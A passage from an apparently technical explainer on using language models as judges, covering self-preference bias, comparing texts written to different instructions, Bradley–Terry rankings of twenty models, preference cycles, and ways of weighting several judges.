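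Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. After these changes, overall self-preference was practically zero. With labels, judges scored selections about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called them the judge's own, regardless of who had made them. The judges scored one selection at a time, so the effect on a direct comparison could be larger or smaller.

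Neither study included a fine-tuned judge. The standard prompt for Prometheus 2 has no field for an author, but an answer can still contain a signature or a phrase such as "as an AI language model". These are easy to remove before any model judges the answer.

### Texts that answer different instructions

Prometheus 2 takes one instruction, two answers to it and one criterion. Some comparisons don't fit this format, such as those between student essays on different topics, or between conversations from two chatbots that served different customers.

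A user could put both instructions in the field meant for one, but Prometheus 2 wasn't trained on such inputs, and the earlier judges did badly when the format changed. Replacing both with a vague instruction, such as "Write a good essay", keeps the format but leaves out what each text was supposed to do. The safest option is to score each text separately against its own instruction. Prometheus 2 was trained to do this, but it loses some accuracy that way, as it did on MT-Bench.

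A general model can read both instructions, and the prompt can define "better". That definition can determine which text wins. Suppose one text explains to an eight-year-old why we always see the same side of the Moon, and the other explains it to a physics student. The second may win if the model is asked which text better follows its own instruction, but the first should win if the model is asked which one a child would understand.

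The user has to tell any judge how to weigh a perfect answer to an easy question against a partial answer to a hard one. A general model may favour the text on the more interesting topic, and showing the texts in both orders won't reveal this. It may also lose track of which instruction belongs to which text. In LLMBar, even GPT-4 sometimes chose a polished answer to the wrong instruction. Current models are probably better at this, but this is worth testing on a few pairs with obvious winners.

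Comparison works better when the texts have the same form and purpose. The research ideas in LigBench had the same format and were judged on the same criterion, and both GPT-5 and the fine-tuned judges compared them with some success, even though the ideas did not answer a common instruction.

If the texts come from two systems, differences between their instructions can also look like differences between the systems. A chatbot may win because it received easier questions. Having both systems answer the same questions avoids this and lets you use Prometheus 2 in its normal format.

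### Checking for reliance on the source

The easiest check uses a few hundred pairs with human or otherwise independent labels. It compares the judge's accuracy with that of a baseline that, for each pair, picks the source that won more often in the other pairs. It then measures the judge's accuracy separately on the pairs that each source won. In the example at the start of this section, the judge that follows style is right on 100% of A's wins and 0% of B's, while the judge that reads the answers is right on 70% of both. Yang and colleagues recommend building test sets in which each source wins equally often within every pairing, so that knowing the source gives no advantage. They also recommend matching lengths and having several people label each pair.

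Same-source pairs provide another check, because recognising the author cannot help a judge choose between them. A judge that scores 75% on mixed pairs and 52% on same-source pairs may be relying on style, or it may just find the same-source pairs harder, as most of the 20 judges of image questions did. The gap is therefore a reason to investigate further, but is not proof by itself.

When there are no labels, a user can compare judges from unrelated model families. If GPT models win with a GPT judge and lose with a Claude or Gemini judge, the ranking depends on the judge. Many evaluations skip this step. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found that 27 of 49 healthcare studies used only GPT models as judges, and that two tested whether judges favoured their own outputs. They warn that a judge from the same family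 as the model under test is likely to miss the same medical errors, so the two may agree because they lack the same knowledge.

A fine-tuned judge's family includes its base model and whichever model wrote its training data. GPT-4 wrote training data for Prometheus 2, so Prometheus 2 is a weaker check on GPT-4's verdicts than a judge with no connection to GPT-4. Even unrelated judges can favor the same style, as the untrained models did on EmoPrefer, so their agreement does not prove that the text they chose is better.

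Rewriting both texts in a neutral style before judging is less reliable. It roughly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini, but on the pairs with human labels, GPT-4's bias towards related models was slightly higher with paraphrasing (18.7 points) than without it (17.8). The rewriting model can also correct a mistake or add one, so that the judge compares texts that neither source wrote.

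## GPT-5 and M-Prometheus as judges in a ranking of twenty models

Someone comparing many chatbots usually wants a ranking, which combines thousands of verdicts on single pairs. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) ranked 20 models twice, once with GPT-5 as the judge and once with M-Prometheus, a fine-tuned judge from the Prometheus family. They compared both rankings with Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by visitors' votes.

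### M-Prometheus

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built *M-Prometheus* to judge texts in languages other than English. They fine-tuned the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. According to Unbabel's model card for *M-Prometheus-7B*, the training set has 480,000 examples, 300,000 of which are the English data from Prometheus 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest: 100,000 judgments of answers in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, and 80,000 scored translations.

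The new pairs are easier to judge than those for Prometheus 2 because only one in five has a gap of a single point, compared with two in five. The team paired the answer written to earn a 5 with each of the other four answers, and the one written to earn a 4 with the one written to earn a 2. About half of the new examples have no reference answer, so M-Prometheus was trained partly on judging without one.

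The training helped with other languages but not with English. On MM-Eval, a test in up to 18 languages, the 14B M-Prometheus judge was right on 77.3% of the pairs, against 68.2% for its base model and 71.9% for GPT-4o. On RewardBench, which is in English, it scored 79.7%, below its base model (82.4%) and GPT-4o (86.0%). The choice of base model mattered more on RewardBench. When Pombal and colleagues trained two 7B models on the Prometheus 2 data, the one made from Mistral scored 70.8% and the one made from Qwen2.5 scored 77.7%.

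The ranking study used English questions and the 14B M-Prometheus judge. It did not test Qwen2.5-14B without judge training as a judge, and that model might have ranked the twenty models just as well.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The 20 models are mostly small or old, ranging from Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters to Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Each model answered the opening turn of the 80 MT-Bench questions and four rewordings of each question by GPT-5.2, which makes 400 prompts. With 20 models, there are 190 pairs of answers to each prompt, so each judge had to compare 76,000 pairs.

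To turn the verdicts into a ranking, Huang, Sun and Yang used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method from 1952. It gives each model *i* a score θᵢ and assumes that the probability of *i* beating *j* is:

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The quantity e^θ can be read as a model's strength. Suppose models A, B and C each answer 30 questions, and a judge compares every pair of answers to each question. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit the invented win counts below exactly.

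| Match | Wins | Predicted share of wins for the first model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20–10 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| B against C | 20–10 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| A against C | 24–6 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would work equally well. Real counts rarely fit a set of scores exactly, so a program looks for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

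When every model is compared with every other equally often, as in this study, the Bradley–Terry method ranks them by total wins (here 44, 30 and 16). The method is more useful on a site like Chatbot Arena, where some chatbots face stronger opponents than others and ranking by total wins would be unfair.

### Preference cycles

A judge may prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen because it made a mistake on a close pair, or because it picked A over B for accuracy, B over C for detail, and C over A for clarity. If each of those matches ended 20–10, every model would have 30 wins out of 60. The Bradley–Terry model would then give all three the same strength and wrongly predict 15–15 for each match.

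Twenty models form 1,140 groups of three. If a judge tossed a coin for every pair, about 285 of these groups would form cycles, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three models are cycles. Huang, Sun and Yang counted the cycles of three and four models in each judge's verdicts on each prompt. They included contradictions involving ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. For both judges, prompts with more cycles tended to produce rankings further from the Arena's.

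They therefore kept only the 25 prompts with the fewest cycles out of the 50 in each of the eight MT-Bench categories. They then drew 20 of those at random, ranked the models from the verdicts on them, and repeated the draw 100 times.

The filter removes erratic verdicts but cannot detect a consistent bias. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C.

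### How close the rankings came

The study measures the distance between two rankings as *d* = (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones, and ρ = 1 − 2*d*. These are the averages over the eight categories:

| Judge | Distance, unfiltered | ρ | Distance, filtered | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.068 | 0.864 | 0.056 | 0.888 |
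| M-Prometheus-14B | 0.083 | 0.834 | 0.070 | 0.860 |

GPT-5 was slightly closer than M-Prometheus to the human ranking. With 20 models, these distances mean that a model's position was typically off by about three places (root mean square 2.7 to 3.3), and the two judges' errors differed by about a third of a place. M-Prometheus with filtering did almost as well as GPT-5 without it.

The table shows the distances by category, multiplied by 1,000.

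| Category | GPT-5, unfiltered | M-Prometheus, unfiltered | GPT-5, filtered | M-Prometheus, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 75 | 66 | 70 | 52 |
| Maths | 28 | 41 | 24 | 20 |
| Reasoning | 51 | 57 | 54 | 56 |
| Extraction | 99 | 118 | 49 | 55 |
| Humanities | 44 | 88 | 61 | 90 |
| Science and technology | 46 | 59 | 47 | 72 |
| Roleplay | 57 | 79 | 44 | 53 |
| Writing | 142 | 159 | 102 | 159 |

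M-Prometheus was closer on coding with or without the filter, and on maths only with the filter. GPT-5 was closer on everything else, most clearly on the humanities. Both judges did worst on writing, where taste matters most.

Small differences within a category mean little, because each category has only ten original questions. The study's confidence intervals cover only the random draws of prompts, not the effect of using other questions or other models. Only coding, maths and writing have an exact counterpart on the Arena leaderboard, so the team used the nearest category for the rest. Roleplay was a poor match because they compared it with the Arena's ranking for multi-turn conversations, although the judges had seen only opening turns.

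The benefit of filtering was also uneven. Nearly all of GPT-5's net improvement came from extraction and writing, while its humanities ranking got worse. A simpler method, which skips the filter and counts how many opponents each model beat on most prompts, gave average distances of 0.065 for GPT-5 and 0.074 for M-Prometheus. For M-Prometheus, the simpler method achieved about two thirds of the improvement that filtering did.

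### An uneven contest

The two judges followed different procedures. M-Prometheus compared every pair of answers in both orders. If the two verdicts agreed, that result stood. If they disagreed, M-Prometheus scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and the higher score won, with equal scores counting as a tie. GPT-5 compared each pair only once and could declare a tie directly.

M-Prometheus therefore had protection against position bias that GPT-5 lacked. GPT-5 might well have had a larger lead if it had also seen both orders, but the study did not test this. A statistical correction for position bias takes less computation than judging every pair twice. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (Fathullah and Gales, 2025) adds a term to the ranking model for the advantage of one position, like home advantage in football, and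 estimates it from the verdicts along with the scores. Fathullah and Gales also found that choosing each new pair by how likely it is to be ranked in the wrong order cuts the number of comparisons needed by about half.

The study compares M-Prometheus with GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6. But a newer judge would not necessarily produce a ranking closer to the Arena's, because that also depends on what kinds of mistakes it makes.

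### When wrong verdicts still give the right order

Suppose model A wrote the better answer to 60% of the questions and model B to 40%. A judge that is right on 75% of pairs, whichever model wrote the better answer, gives A 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the wins. The judge's mistakes shrink A's lead from 20 percentage points to 10, but A still ranks first, and with enough questions that lead is clear.

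Another judge might be biased toward B's style, and be right on 90% of the pairs B should win but only 70% of those A should win. Its overall accuracy is higher, at 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 78%. But it gives A only 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of the wins, so it wrongly ranks B first. More questions would only make that ranking look more certain.

Huang, Sun and Yang work out how many prompts a judge of the harmless kind needs. They assume that each verdict is right with probability ½ + *p*, independently of all the others, and that the majority of verdicts decides each pair. For a large number of models *n*, the number of prompts needed to recover the whole order is about:

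4 ln *n* / ln(1 / (1 − 4*p*²))

For 20 models and a judge that is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.2), this gives roughly 69 prompts. Using only prompts without cycles halves the number, but the judge may have to go through far more prompts to find that many. The proof does not cover a judge that favors B's style, because such a judge is more likely to be wrong than right on some pairs of models, or its errors are correlated.

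Han and Kim (2026) found both kinds of judge in a test of newer models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five general models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each pair in both orders. The answers came from nine systems, and a visitor had voted on each pair. The table shows each judge's agreement with the votes on single pairs (Cohen's kappa) and the rank correlation between its ranking of the nine systems and the human one.

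| Judge | Kappa, single pairs | ρ, ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.967 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.967 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.783 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.783 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.217 |
| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 0.900 |

All five judges agreed poorly with the votes on single pairs, partly because a single visitor's vote is noisy and partly because the test left out human ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Yet Flash-Lite and Haiku, two cheap models, ranked the systems almost exactly as the voters did. For 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to identify the voters' favourite reliably. Eight of those pairs required at least 50 human votes.

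GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, did not reliably pick the voters' favourite in 16 of the 23 pairs, even with samples of up to 100 verdicts. It picked Anthropic's systems much more often than the voters did, and collecting more verdicts does not correct that kind of error. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own providers, though Flash-Lite's preference hardly affected the ranking.

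Haiku's judgments are closer than Opus's to those of Arena visitors, but visitors may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, so the results do not show that Haiku is the better judge in general. The same caution applies to the comparison of GPT-5 and M-Prometheus, which also used the Arena as its standard.

Errors that depend on the source of a text can reverse a ranking. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, human assessors ranked a group of "oracle" systems above all the systems that used a language model to order the results. Language model judges ranked every one of those systems above the oracles.

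### Weighting several judges

When several judges are used as a safeguard, a simple majority vote gives a bad judge the same weight as a good one. In Han and Kim's test, the majority vote of five judges produced a better ranking than three of them did alone and a worse one than the other two. Accepting only the conclusions that two judges share can leave many pairs undecided, and it doesn't always improve accuracy. Haiku and Luna agreed on a clear winner for only 8 of the 23 pairs of systems, and were right on 7. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 and were right on 22, no better than either alone.

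Two methods from 2026 estimate from the verdicts alone how much weight each judge deserves. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number γₖ for each judge *k* to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

If two models' scores differ by 1, a judge with γ = 2 picks the stronger one 88% of the time. A judge with γ = 0.1 picks it only 52% of the time, so its verdicts provide almost no information about the order. A program estimates the models' scores and the judges' γ together. Judges whose verdicts fit the emerging ranking get a high γ and influence it more.

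With ten judges and 20 early chatbots from Chatbot Arena, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 for equal weights. Its remaining error is equivalent to three swaps between neighbours. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most people would have put it at the time, but its score of 0.728 was almost the same as Claude-v1's 0.725.

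In another test, Xu and colleagues combined six weak judges with two strong ones. Weighting the judges raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But they produced the reference by applying the same weighting method to all their data, so the test favours that method.

A good judge can still get a low γ. In that group, DeepSeek-R1 70B got a γ of 0.046, close to guessing, although it had beaten most trained judges in the JudgePanel tests. The prompt or the way the program read its answers may not have suited it. The weight γ describes a judge in one set-up, so when it is near zero, it is worth checking the raw outputs before concluding that the model is a bad judge.

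Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, divide the score difference by a number σₖ for each judge, which has the same effect as multiplying by γₖ. They fit the model to the probability a judge gives each answer instead of just its verdict. This uses more information, but it only works with judges whose probabilities are available, which in practice means open models.

They tested it with eight small open models that compared news summaries. The average correlation with human scores was 0.505 with weights and 0.494 without. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. Weighting was therefore barely better than using the best judge alone, but someone without human labels would not know which judge was best. The estimated weights identified the better judges fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 with performance. They correlated more strongly with freedom from cycles,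 at 0.90, so they mainly measure how consistent a judge is.

Neither method can correct a bias that most of the judges share. If six of eight judges prefer longer answers, the ranking will favour longer answers, and the two judges without that preference will look unreliable. Xu and colleagues assume that judges make their errors independently once the models' scores and the judges' γ are known. In Han and Kim's data, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite together disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs where none of them declared a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of those human votes were probably odd choices by one visitor, since the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which of two systems was better.
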